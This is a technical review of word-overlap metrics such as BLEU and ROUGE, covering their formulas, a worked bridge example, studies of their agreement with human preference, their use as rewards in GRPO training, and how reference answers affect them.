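# Word-overlap scores as stand-ins for human preference and factual accuracy

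## How word-overlap scores are computed and what they stand in for

A word-overlap score rates a text by counting the words and short word sequences it shares with another text. The two best-known are BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy), developed for machine translation in 2002, and ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), developed for automatic summarisation in 2004. Both compare the text under test, here called the response, with a reference, which is an answer treated as good, traditionally because a competent person wrote it. *Text Generation* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026), a review of 257 papers, sorts evaluation methods into model-free, model-based and human. BLEU and ROUGE are model-free because a program can compute them by counting, without a trained model.

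Word-overlap scores are attractive because they take much less effort than human evaluation. Lin estimated in *ROUGE* (2004) that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a summarisation contest sponsored by the US standards institute NIST, would take more than 3,000 hours of human effort. Translations are no easier to judge, because the judges have to be bilingual. Training a language model on a score requires even more scoring. A run over 5,000 prompts with, say, eight sampled responses to each needs 40,000 scores while the run is in progress. *TensorBLEU* (2025) describes a version of BLEU for this situation, which scores each sentence on the graphics processor during training.

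An overlap score is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. In current practice it stands in for both human preference, which is which of two responses people would rather have, and factual accuracy, which is whether the claims in a response are true. A reader who cannot check a date may well prefer a fluent answer with the wrong year to a clumsy one with the right year, so evidence that a score matches preference is not evidence that it matches accuracy. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *BLEUBERI* that BLEU comes close to large trained scorers in picking the response that people preferred, and also that models trained on BLEU give more factually grounded answers.

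### BLEU

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. The phrase "the bridge opened" contains three 1-grams (unigrams), two 2-grams (bigrams) and one 3-gram. BLEU starts from n-gram precision, the share of the response's n-grams that also occur in the reference.

Plain precision is easy to cheat. If the reference contains the word "the" once, the response "the the the the the" has a unigram precision of 5/5. BLEU therefore clips the count: an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, which brings this response down to 1/5. With several references, the limit is the highest count in any one of them. For each length n, the clipped precision is

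$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(\text{count of } g \text{ in response},\ \text{count of } g \text{ in reference}\big)}{\sum_{g} \text{count of } g \text{ in response}}$$

where the sums run over the distinct n-grams g of the response. BLEU normally uses n = 1 to 4 and takes the geometric mean of the four precisions.

Precision has an obvious hole. A response of two safe words can score 1. Recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that turn up in the response, would close it, but recall has no clear meaning when a response faces several references at once, as Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, explain. BLEU uses a brevity penalty (BP) instead, a factor that lowers the score of responses shorter than the reference. With c for the length of the response and r for the length of the reference (the closest in length, if there are several):

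$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4}\tfrac{1}{4}\log p_n\Big),\qquad \text{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c\le r\end{cases}$$

The score runs from 0 to 1, though translation papers usually multiply it by 100.

A geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero, so a response that shares no 4-gram with the reference gets a BLEU of 0 however many single words match. This hardly matters when BLEU is used as designed, because the evaluator totals the matches over a whole test set before computing the four precisions, and some 4-gram will match somewhere. For single sentences, however, BLEU often correlates poorly with human judgement, and Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, blame the geometric mean. They compare seven ways of smoothing, which means replacing the zero with a small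 positive value, and anyone who scores single responses with BLEU has to choose one.

Besides smoothing, a BLEU score depends on how the program splits text into words, such as whether it treats "1932," with its comma as the same token as "1932", and on whether it ignores capitalisation. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) found differences of up to 1.8 points on the 100-point scale between commonly used configurations, mostly because researchers had split and normalised the reference differently. A difference that size is easily large enough to reverse a close ranking, so scores reported without their settings are hard to compare. Post introduced SacreBLEU, a program that standardises these choices, to address the problem.

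### ROUGE and its relatives

ROUGE-N turns the fraction round. Lin defined it as n-gram recall, with the reference's n-grams in the denominator:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\text{number of matching n-grams}}{\text{number of n-grams in the reference}}$$

ROUGE counts matches using the same clipping rule as BLEU. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts bigrams. When there are several references, Lin's package scores the response against each and keeps the highest score.

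ROUGE-L drops the fixed n. It looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of m words and a response of k words:

$$R=\frac{\text{LCS}}{m},\qquad P=\frac{\text{LCS}}{k},\qquad F=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R+\beta^2 P}$$

In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman." "Police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one bigram with it, so ROUGE-2 gives them the same score. ROUGE-L gives them 0.75 and 0.5, because their longest common subsequences with the reference are three and two words long. But ROUGE-L also fails to distinguish some sentences. It gives "the gunman police killed" the same 0.5 as "the gunman kill police," because the longest common subsequence can include "the gunman" or "police killed" but not both.

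The DUC organisers set the weight β so high that only recall counted. The contest asked for summaries of set sizes, from about 10 words to about 400, so a system had little room to gain recall by writing more. Chat answers have no such limit, and most current toolkits report F1 (β = 1) for both ROUGE-N and ROUGE-L. For texts of more than one sentence, the program can compute ROUGE-L by treating the whole text as one string or by following Lin's summary-level rule, which takes each reference sentence in turn and pools the words that any response sentence matches in order. The two methods give different results, and published scores are not always labelled with the variant used.

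METEOR and chrF often appear alongside BLEU and ROUGE. METEOR, which Banerjee and Lavie proposed, matches individual words, including synonyms and words that share a stem. It weights recall far above precision and reduces the score by up to half when the matched words are in scattered fragments. chrF counts sequences of characters instead of words, so "opens" gets partial credit against "opened".

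### One example by hand

Suppose the prompt is "When did the bridge open, and how many lanes does it carry?" and the reference is "the bridge opened in 1932 and carries eight lanes", which has nine words. A model responds "the bridge opened in 1932", which has five.

All five unigrams, four bigrams, three 3-grams and two 4-grams in the response occur in the reference, so every precision is 1, and so is their geometric mean. BLEU therefore equals the brevity penalty, which applies because the response is shorter than the reference, and is exp(1 − 9/5) = exp(−0.8) = 0.449. ROUGE-1 recall is 5/9, or 0.556, precision is 1, and F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.714. The longest common subsequence is the whole response, so ROUGE-L gives the same figures as ROUGE-1.

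Of two other responses to the same prompt, "It has eight lanes and dates from 1932" answers both halves of the question in different words, while "The bridge did open and it does carry many lanes" answers neither. The table gives all three responses, with the simplest form of smoothing, which adds 1 to both the matches and the total for every n above 1.

| Response | BLEU | BLEU, smoothed | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
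|---|---|---|---|---|
| the bridge opened in 1932 | 0.449 | 0.449 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| it has eight lanes and dates from 1932 | 0 | 0.206 | 0.471 | 0.235 |
| the bridge did open and it does carry many lanes | 0 | 0.183 | 0.421 | 0.421 |

None of the scores ranks the only complete answer first. Unsmoothed BLEU ties it with the empty answer because neither has a matching 3-gram. ROUGE-L scores it well below the empty answer because "1932" and "eight lanes" appear in the opposite order from the reference, so the LCS can include only one of them. Smoothed BLEU and ROUGE-1 rank it above the empty answer, by 0.02 and 0.05 respectively.

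An invented example can't show how often these scores go wrong, but it does show why they can. With a single reference, they all count a different wording as an error, and none gives "1932" more weight than "and".

### Three texts to compare a response with

A word-overlap score can be computed for any two texts. Its meaning depends on which of three possible texts the response is compared with.

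BLEU and ROUGE were defined to measure how much a text's wording overlaps with a reference, an answer that someone has already accepted as good. The score can be no more reliable than the reference, and it indicates factual accuracy only to the extent that the reference is accurate and the matching words are the ones that state the facts.

Overlap with the prompt measures how much a response repeats the question. All ten words of the empty answer above come from the prompt, so its unigram precision against the prompt is 1. Moderate overlap may only mean that the response is on topic, but a large amount is prompt echoing. A good reference usually repeats words from the prompt too, so copying the prompt can also raise a response's overlap with the reference. The words the empty answer shared with the reference were "the", "bridge", "and" and "lanes", all of which also appear in the prompt.

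When a task supplies a source document, as in summarisation or answering questions about a report, a response can be scored on its word overlap with that document. High overlap means that the response copies the document's wording or stays close to it. At best, this is evidence of faithfulness, which is whether the document supports the claims in the response. A response with high overlap can still be unfaithful, because dropping one "not" can reverse a claim while leaving nearly every word in place. A faithful response can also be factually wrong, as when a summary repeats a newspaper's mistake.

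The statement that a response "has high ROUGE" leaves unclear which text the response was compared with. In published work, that text is nearly always a reference, but the same function can also compare the response with a prompt or source document.

### Whole systems and single answers

BLEU and ROUGE began as tools for comparing systems. Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU in 2002 because human evaluation of translations was slow and expensive, and developers wanted to know after each change whether the system as a whole had improved. Banerjee and Lavie say that BLEU was meant only for aggregate counts over an entire test set.

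Lin tested ROUGE in a similar way. In one of the DUC 2001 tasks, 12 systems each summarised documents in about 100 words, and people judged 149 summaries per system. Lin computed each system's average ROUGE score and average human rating, then correlated the two across the 12 systems. The judges had rated how much of the content of one human-written summary the system's summary covered. That judgement of shared content is much closer to what ROUGE counts than a judgement of preference or factual accuracy would be.

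Word-overlap scores are much more reliable when averaged over many responses. Whether a given response uses the same synonym as the reference writer is partly luck. Over 149 summaries, that luck mostly cancels out if it affects all systems equally, but it can't cancel out in the score for a single response. For example, Banerjee and Lavie found that on the same Chinese-to-English data, METEOR's correlation with human ratings was 0.964 across seven whole systems and 0.331 across single sentences.

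Translation and summarisation also allow a narrower range of good answers than chat does. A source sentence determines most of what its translation has to convey, but many very different poems could satisfy the same request. Chang and colleagues themselves list the lack of a single right answer as one reason to doubt that reference-based scores could work for general instructions.

### Preference pairs, reward models and reinforcement learning

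Data on what people want from a chat model usually consist of preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt, two responses and a label for the response that a person preferred. Chang and colleagues took theirs from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two models and vote on the answers. Researchers can test any scorer on these pairs by scoring both responses and checking whether the person preferred the one with the higher score. The agreement rate is the share of pairs where this happens, and guessing gets 50%. Each comparison is between single answers, so BLEU and ROUGE lose the averaging that helped them in their original role.

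A reward model is a model trained on such pairs to give a single response a score. The standard link between scores and votes is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

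Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded votes as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log P(preferred ≻ rejected) over the pairs. The formula uses only differences between scores, so the absolute level of a reward has no meaning on its own. Once trained, a reward model needs no reference text, which is its great practical advantage over BLEU. But it requires human votes for training and a large network to compute every score. Chang and colleagues found BLEU up to 48 times faster than a reward model with 8 billion parameters. A reward model is also still a proxy. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job, scoring the quality of a text, and that two research communities have been rediscovering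 each other's problems.

Reinforcement learning can use an overlap score as a reward. The language model in training, called the policy, writes responses, a reward function scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more probable. Chang and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four responses have BLEU scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation about 0.07, so the last response gets an advantage of roughly +1.4, the first −1.4 and the middle two 0. The update then makes the last response more probable and the first less probable. The procedure is the same whether the scores come from a reward model or from counting n-grams. Gehrmann traces the use of overlap scores as rewards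 in translation, image captioning and summarisation to the years before reward models trained on human preferences became dominant.

GRPO uses a score for a harder task than Papineni's group or Lin had in mind. The score has to rank several responses to the same prompt, all from the same model and often similar. Consistent ranking errors do not average out, because the policy learns them.

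## Measuring agreement with human preference

The agreement rate measures how well a scorer ranks responses to the same prompt. It takes a few lines of code to compute, but it is harder to decide which pairs to include, how to treat ties and what to compare the result with.

### Computing an agreement rate

An evaluator first draws a random sample of preference pairs whose prompts and response-writing models resemble those in the intended use. Some of the votes will be ties. A scorer that returns decimals rarely gives two responses the same score, so evaluators often drop the tied pairs. They can instead count each tie as half a success, the average result of a coin toss. If a fifth of the votes are ties, a scorer that agrees with 74% of the decided votes gets 69% when ties count half (0.8 × 74 + 0.2 × 50 = 69.2).

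The metric's scores can tie too, as when unsmoothed BLEU gives both responses 0. Those pairs should also count as half an agreement. A program that only checks whether A's score is greater than B's will treat every tie as a preference for B.

With N pairs, the agreement rate is

$$A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i,\qquad a_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the preferred response has the higher score}\\ \tfrac12 & \text{if the scores are equal}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

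and its 95% margin of error is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{N}}$$

For 74.2% agreement on 889 pairs, the margin of error is plus or minus 2.9 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 7,400 pairs. The formula treats the pairs as independent, so it gives too small a margin when several pairs share a prompt. In that case, the evaluator should estimate the margin by resampling whole prompts.

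Two scorers tested on the same pairs need a different calculation. The pairs that both get right, or both get wrong, contain no information about which scorer is better. If the first scorer alone is right on b pairs and the second alone on c, then

$$\text{gap}=\frac{b-c}{N},\qquad \text{margin}\approx\frac{1.96}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

The margin therefore depends on how often the scorers disagree, and readers can't work that out from the two agreement rates alone. Published comparisons should include b and c.

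An agreement rate means little without comparisons. Choosing between two responses at random would match human preference 50% of the time. A more important baseline is always choosing the longer response, because people tend to prefer longer responses and a score that can't beat this baseline may be measuring little besides length. A reward model's agreement rate shows what a scorer trained to predict human preference can reach.

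People agree with one another well short of 100% of the time when they compare summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found that researchers at OpenAI agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, give or take 4 points. The labellers hired and trained for the study agreed with the researchers on 77%.

A scorer can agree with human votes more often than two people agree with each other. Suppose that on every pair of responses, a fraction q of people prefer the more popular one. Two people then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², while a scorer that always picks the popular response agrees with a single voter with probability q. If two people agree 73% of the time, q is 0.84, so the best possible scorer agrees with 84% of votes. In practice, q varies between pairs. In the extreme case where opinion on each pair is either unanimous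 or evenly split, the best possible scorer agrees with only 73% of votes, the same rate as two people. The ceiling is therefore between 73% and 84%, and a scorer's agreement with 77% of votes does not show that it judges better than a person.

### Ranking systems is an easier test

BLEU became accepted in translation because it could rank whole systems. A score can rank systems well and still be nearly useless for choosing between two responses.

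Suppose that when two systems translate the same sentence, a score rates the better system's translation higher only 55% of the time. If the score's errors are independent across sentences and roughly normally distributed, the better system has the higher average over n sentences with probability Φ(0.126√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 55% for one sentence, 90% for 100 sentences and practically 100% for 1,000. The score would therefore be excellent for comparing systems on a large test set, but barely better than noise for comparing single responses during training.

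Averaging doesn't remove errors that always favour the same system. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) gives an example from the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which has run a contest for automatic metrics since 2007. In 2006, Callison-Burch and colleagues pointed out that BLEU tended to give low scores to strong rule-based systems, which translate by explicit rules instead of statistics learned from text. Ehud Reiter's 2018 review then showed that BLEU's correlation with human scores for translation between English and German changed every year from 2006 to 2016. Mathur and colleagues think the rule-based systems may explain why the correlation was low for most of the years up to 2012. BLEU itself had hardly changed, so a correlation measured on one set of systems may not hold for the next.

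Mathur and colleagues analysed the 2019 contest, where BLEU's correlations looked high. Annotators had rated each translation from 0 to 100, typically giving 1,500 to 2,500 ratings per system. The usual measure of agreement, Pearson's correlation, is very sensitive to outliers. One obviously terrible system can produce a high correlation even if the score ranks the rest badly. Mathur and colleagues therefore removed systems whose human scores were far from the median and recomputed the correlations. The table gives some of the results for BLEU and for ESIM, a trained neural metric.

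| Translation | Systems, with and without outliers | BLEU, with | BLEU, without | ESIM, with | ESIM, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 22, 20 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| English to Kazakh | 11, 9 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| German to Czech | 11, 10 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| English to Finnish | 12, 11 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Gujarati to English | 11, 10 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

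Removing outliers lowered BLEU's correlation with human judgments in ten of the twelve language pairs that had them. Most of the drops were small, and in Gujarati the correlation rose because BLEU had scored the outlier too high. The analysis therefore doesn't show that BLEU's system-level correlation depends mainly on outliers. The effect was much larger for YiSi-2, which compares a translation with its source sentence instead of a reference. Its correlation in English to German fell from 0.92 to −0.01 when the two outliers were removed.

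Correlations among a few similar systems are also unstable. In German to English, BLEU correlated perfectly with the human scores for the systems ranked second to fifth, but the correlation for the top four was −1, even though the two sets share three systems. Mathur and colleagues suspect that the systems were too close in quality for their order to mean much. Developers face the same problem whenever they compare a model with last week's version. Mathur and colleagues conclude that developers who rely on a metric alone must either demand unrealistically large gains or accept many changes that people wouldn't regard as improvements, and that metrics are no substitute for human evaluation. Freitag and colleagues put the words "Stop Using BLEU" in the title of their report on the 2022 contest.

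### Single responses before 2025

Word-overlap scores agreed less well with human preference outside translation. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu and colleagues, 2016) studied automatic metrics for dialogue. For summaries of Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with the choices of trained labellers. The summaries had to be under 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the references were summaries that the posters had added themselves.

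ROUGE agreed with the labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models, which were trained to imitate the reference summaries. On summaries from a better model, which Stiennon and colleagues had trained on human preferences, its agreement fell to about 50%, while reward models still agreed with the labellers 62% of the time. In this case ROUGE also misranked whole systems, scoring the supervised models slightly higher than the preference-trained ones, whose summaries the labellers clearly preferred.

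One reason is that the labellers preferred the better models' summaries to the references. Once responses are better than the reference, similarity to it is no longer a sign of quality.

In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) tested a dozen metrics on paragraph-length answers. They hired experts in seven fields, from biology to law, who compared pairs of answers and explained their choices, spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question. Each pair contained either one answer from GPT-3 and one from Reddit, or two from Reddit. They added votes from two earlier projects, a 2021 study by Krishna and colleagues and OpenAI's WebGPT, a model that answers questions using web searches. They also trained their own scorer, based on a small language model called Longformer, on part of the WebGPT votes.

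| Pairs | Number | ROUGE | Length baseline | Trained scorer | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert judgements | 129 (ROUGE: 109) | 58% | 68% | 67% | 80% |
| WebGPT, human against model | 637 | 53% | 52% | 62% | 73% |
| WebGPT, model against model | 1,923 | 53% | 57% | 59% | 73% |
| Krishna and colleagues, human against model | 419 | 43% | 61% | 60% | – |
| Krishna and colleagues, model against model | 370 | 52% | 48% | 62% | – |

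ROUGE's best result was 58% agreement with the experts, but on 109 pairs the margin of error is 9 points, so this can't be distinguished from chance. Its 53% agreement on the largest set, where the margin is about 2 points, is probably better than chance but worse than always choosing the longer answer. The 43% result comes from pairs in which people chose the human-written answer 81% of the time, so ROUGE must often have scored the model's answer higher.

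Even the experts agreed with one another on only 80% of pairs. Xu and colleagues argue that these disagreements were mostly about priorities, such as whether completeness matters more than readability. They doubt that a single overall score for a long answer is meaningful, an objection that would apply to reward models as much as to ROUGE.

Other kinds of metrics also have trouble with single responses. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 48 published metrics and picked the best for each of five tasks. They scored each metric by Kendall's τ, the share of output pairs that it orders as people do minus the share it orders the other way. The best metrics' scores ranged from 0.07 for travel plans to 0.33 for the helpfulness of chatbot replies. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.33 means that the metric agrees with people on about 66% of pairs. This test is harder than choosing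 between two responses to the same prompt, because it compares outputs written for different prompts. Sentence simplification was the only task with references, and the best metric for it reached 0.25, or roughly 62% agreement.

### The BLEUBERI result

The agreement rates that Chang and colleagues reported in 2025 were therefore surprising. They started with a release of 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations and removed ties and any conversation in which the prompt or a response was shorter than 10 words or longer than 512 tokens. They then drew 1,000 prompts at random and discarded 100 that a language model couldn't assign to a task type. Arena data have no reference answers, so they used nine language models to write them. Some models refused some prompts, and dropping those prompts left 889.

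Chang and colleagues computed BLEU scores against references from five strong models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen-Max. For comparison, they ran two Skywork reward models, which at the time ranked 4th and 11th on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The ranges in the table come from the margin-of-error formula.

| Scorer | Agreement rate | 95% range |
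|---|---|---|
| Length baseline | 65.1% | 62.0–68.2% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% | 71.3–77.1% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% | 73.9–79.5% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% | 74.9–80.3% |

The paper gives two figures for the larger reward model, 77.6% in the results section and 75.6% in the introduction, and one is presumably a typing error. The lower figure is possible but less likely, because it would make the larger model slightly worse than the smaller one. Either way, BLEU is only a few points behind the larger model.

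The reward model's 3.4-point lead over BLEU amounts to 30 pairs out of 889. It would exceed its margin of error only if the two metrics disagreed on fewer than about 235 pairs. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 325, and the true gap could be anything from slightly in BLEU's favour to 7 points against it. It is therefore fair to read the data as showing either that "BLEU rivals large reward models" or that "BLEU is clearly somewhat worse". BLEU's 9.1-point lead over the length baseline is much more certain, because its margin of error would be about 5 points even if BLEU and the baseline never made a mistake on the same pair.

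Each of these pairs has only one visitor's vote, so there is no rate of agreement between people to use as a benchmark. The 73% to 80% agreement between people in the older studies is only a rough guide, because they judged different material under different instructions.

Two other scorers that need little compute, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, agreed with human preference about as well as BLEU did. BERTScore compares words by their numerical representations inside a language model, so it can credit synonyms.

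Chang and colleagues scored 18,219 filtered pairs against a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. BLEU came closest to the reward models in writing and code, and did poorly in mathematics and reasoning. Chang and colleagues suggest that equivalent expressions cause much of the poor performance. For example, "x = 1/2" and "x = 0.5" are the same answer, but an n-gram count treats the values as a mismatch. The opposite error must also occur, since a solution with one wrong sign can share nearly all its wording with the reference. They also suspect the tokenizer, which splits text into words and does badly with equations and with languages that don't put spaces between words.

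The mathematics and reasoning group has about 3,000 pairs, so the margin of error on its agreement rate is under 2 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation for a weak result. However, the group is mixed, and over a fifth of it is classification tasks. The multilingual group has only 278 pairs and a margin of about 5 points, which is too wide for fine comparisons.

The good result on writing is more surprising, because writing prompts have many acceptable answers. But the writing group also includes summarising, editing and role-play, and a response can fail at any of these in ways that show on the surface, such as using the wrong format. Chang and colleagues analyse two examples of this. One prompt asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The response people preferred labelled the two languages and gave 6.1 billion, as the reference did, and its BLEU score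 was 0.18, against 0.10 for the other response. The second prompt asked for output in JSON, a structured data format, and BLEU gave a higher score to the response that used it. Both examples were chosen from cases where BLEU agreed with the voter, so they show how BLEU can match human preference but not how often it does.

Combining BLEU with a reward model gave higher agreement than either alone, even with only one reference. The two scores are on different scales, so Chang and colleagues first standardised each one across the whole dataset by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation σ. They then averaged the two. For a pair of responses, the combined score prefers the first if

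$$\frac{\Delta\text{BLEU}}{\sigma_{\text{BLEU}}}+\frac{\Delta\text{RM}}{\sigma_{\text{RM}}}>0$$

where Δ is the first response's score minus the second's and RM is the reward model. When the two scorers disagree, the one with the larger standardised difference decides. An improvement over both means that BLEU was often right, by a wide margin, where the reward model was narrowly wrong. For someone who already has a reward model and a source of references, this may be the most useful result in the study, because the addition costs almost nothing.

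### Why this result differs from the older ones

Better references explain part of the difference. On the same Arena pairs, BLEU agreed with human preference 60.9% of the time when a model with half a billion parameters wrote the single reference, and over 72% of the time when Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o wrote it. The responses and votes were identical, so the reference alone accounted for the gain of more than 11 percentage points. Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summaries were weak references by comparison.

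Reference quality can't be the whole explanation, because even with that very weak reference, BLEU did better than the 57% reported by Stiennon and colleagues and the 53% ROUGE reached on WebGPT's answers. The choice of score probably doesn't explain the difference either, since ROUGE-L matched BLEU on the Arena data. The pairs themselves must have been easier.

Tie removal could explain some of the difference from the expert results, but not the difference from the WebGPT results. Removing ties makes any set of pairs easier because it takes out the closest calls. The experts in Xu and colleagues' study had to pick a winner every time and could only note that the choice was hard, so near-ties stayed in the data as noisy labels. But the WebGPT votes that Xu and colleagues used had no ties either, and ROUGE barely beat chance on them.

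Wide gaps in quality are a better explanation. Arena visitors compare two different models, and one may be much stronger. The length baseline offers some evidence, because it applies the same rule in every study. It reached 65% on Arena, but 57% and 48% on the pairs in the older data where models had written both answers. Crude rules can apparently detect differences between Arena responses more often. The drop in ROUGE's agreement from 57% to 50% is also consistent with this explanation, since it happened when a single well-trained model had written both summaries.

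BLEU could agree with human preference on 74% of pairs overall and still do much worse on the close ones. If half the pairs are lopsided and BLEU gets 90% of them right, it needs only 58% on the close half to average 74%. It would have the same average if it got 74% right on each half. An evaluator can tell these cases apart by grouping the pairs by the difference between the two models' Arena ratings and computing the agreement rate in each group. Removing outlier systems before computing a correlation guards against the same problem.

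The close pairs matter most for training, because GRPO compares several responses from one policy. Chang and colleagues' models improved when trained with BLEU, which suggests that the score carries some information even about close pairs, but doesn't show how often it agrees with human preference on them. Their agreement study also excluded responses of more than 512 tokens, while every model they later trained wrote more than that on average on benchmarks.

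The more direct check is to sample pairs of outputs from the policy, at its usual output length, and ask people which they prefer. With 400 pairs on which people state a preference, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, enough to distinguish a scorer that picks the preferred output 60% of the time from one that guesses at random.

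## Choosing the reference answers

BLEU and ROUGE reward closeness to the reference, so a response can lose points for being better than the reference or for differing from it in style or length. Whoever sets up the score has to decide who writes the references, how many to collect for each prompt and how long they should be.

### Who writes them

BLEU can be less accurate than a simple word count when a very weak model writes the references. In the study by Chang and colleagues, replacing a strong reference writer with Qwen2.5-0.5B lowered BLEU's agreement rate from over 72% to 60.9%, below the length baseline of 65.1%.

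Differences between competent writers matter much less. Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, used four human translations of the same English news into Czech as references. Two came from ordinary translation agencies, one from a high-quality agency, and the most expensive from academics who study translation. BLEU's Kendall's τ with human scores for single sentences was 0.082 with the worse of the two ordinary agency translations, 0.103 with the better one, 0.109 with the high-quality agency's and 0.103 with the academics'. Leaving ties aside, BLEU ordered 54% to 55% of pairs as people did, whichever reference it used.

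The academics probably did no better because they rearranged sentences to make the Czech more natural. Machine translations tended to keep the English structure, so even good ones matched the rearranged reference less often.

Earlier work had found that unusual wording can make a reference more useful. Human translations often keep the word order and vocabulary of the source language (translationese), and a score based on such references favours systems whose output does the same. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, asked linguists to paraphrase the German references from the 2019 WMT contest as much as possible without changing the meaning. BLEU scores for the best systems fell from the mid-40s to about 15, but the ranking of all 22 systems moved closer to the human ranking, with τ rising from 0.72 to 0.79. For the 2018 contest,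 τ rose from 0.75 to 0.91.

People rated the paraphrases as slightly less faithful to the source than the original references, 81.8 against 85.3 out of 100, so the most accurate reference is not always the most useful one. Freitag and colleagues also compared three systems that people had scored 84.5, 86.1 and 87.8. With the original references, the systems' BLEU scores were 39.4, 34.6 and 37.9, which puts the worst system first. With the paraphrases, the scores were 12.5, 12.7 and 12.9, which matches the human ranking, but the gaps are tiny and a random ordering of three systems is right one time in six.

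The matching n-grams suggest that paraphrasing helped by removing much of the credit for stock phrases while keeping the credit for content. For the contest's winning system, the 4-gram that most often matched the original references, at 28 times, was the German for "he said" with its punctuation. The top matches with the paraphrased references included "Wheeling, West Virginia" and "7.5 magnitude earthquake".

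The two translation studies tested different uses of restructured references, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether such references help. Freitag and colleagues ranked whole systems over 1,997 sentences, enough for a few informative matches to add up. Zouhar and Bojar scored single sentences, where a restructured reference may leave almost nothing to match. Training also scores single responses, so heavily paraphrasing the references is riskier there.

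Many existing references are worse than any of these. The reference summaries in XSum, a widely used news dataset, are human-written, yet a 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues found at least one hallucinated word in 76.9% of them. In *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems*, Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues (2024) deliberately degraded references by replacing a growing share of them with three sentences from the source document, chosen at random or taken from its beginning or end. At each step they recomputed the correlation between systems' ROUGE-1 scores and human ratings of relevance (whether a summary contains the main ideas).

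ROUGE-1 was sensitive to the replacements. It became more robust when combined with a second score that measures overlap with the source document and gives most weight to that document's distinctive n-grams. With intact references, the combination raised the correlation from 0.59 to 0.80 on news and from 0.88 to 0.90 on scientific papers, but lowered it from 0.92 to 0.85 on government reports.

### How many to use

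With more references, more wordings can earn credit. Suppose the bridge question from the first section gets a second reference, "it has eight lanes and opened in 1932". The three responses then score as follows.

| Response | Smoothed BLEU, one reference | Smoothed BLEU, two references |
|---|---|---|
| the bridge opened in 1932 | 0.449 | 0.549 |
| it has eight lanes and dates from 1932 | 0.206 | 0.605 |
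| the bridge did open and it does carry many lanes | 0.183 | 0.193 |

The complete answer moves to first place because the second reference happens to share its phrasing, while the empty answer gains almost nothing. But if the second reference had given the year as 1934, BLEU would have credited either date. With each added reference, BLEU also rewards answers for matching any errors in that reference, not only its wording.

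When each document has only one reference summary, the choice of who writes it can determine which system ranks first. In *References Matter*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) used three datasets with several human-written summaries per document. They ranked summarisation systems against randomly drawn references, repeated this 100 times and measured how well the rankings agreed. On two of the datasets, BLEU and ROUGE rankings from different draws mostly had very weak to moderate correlations, and some pairs were negatively correlated. Rankings on the third dataset were much more stable, perhaps because its summaries were limited to 75 characters.

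This instability is unsurprising because people write so differently. On news articles, a human-written summary scored only 28.5 out of 100 on average ROUGE-L against the other human summaries of the same article. ROUGE usually keeps only the score for the best-matching reference, and with this rule it needed 5 to 10 references to become as stable as BERTScore with one. Averaging the scores over all references gave more stable rankings than keeping the highest.

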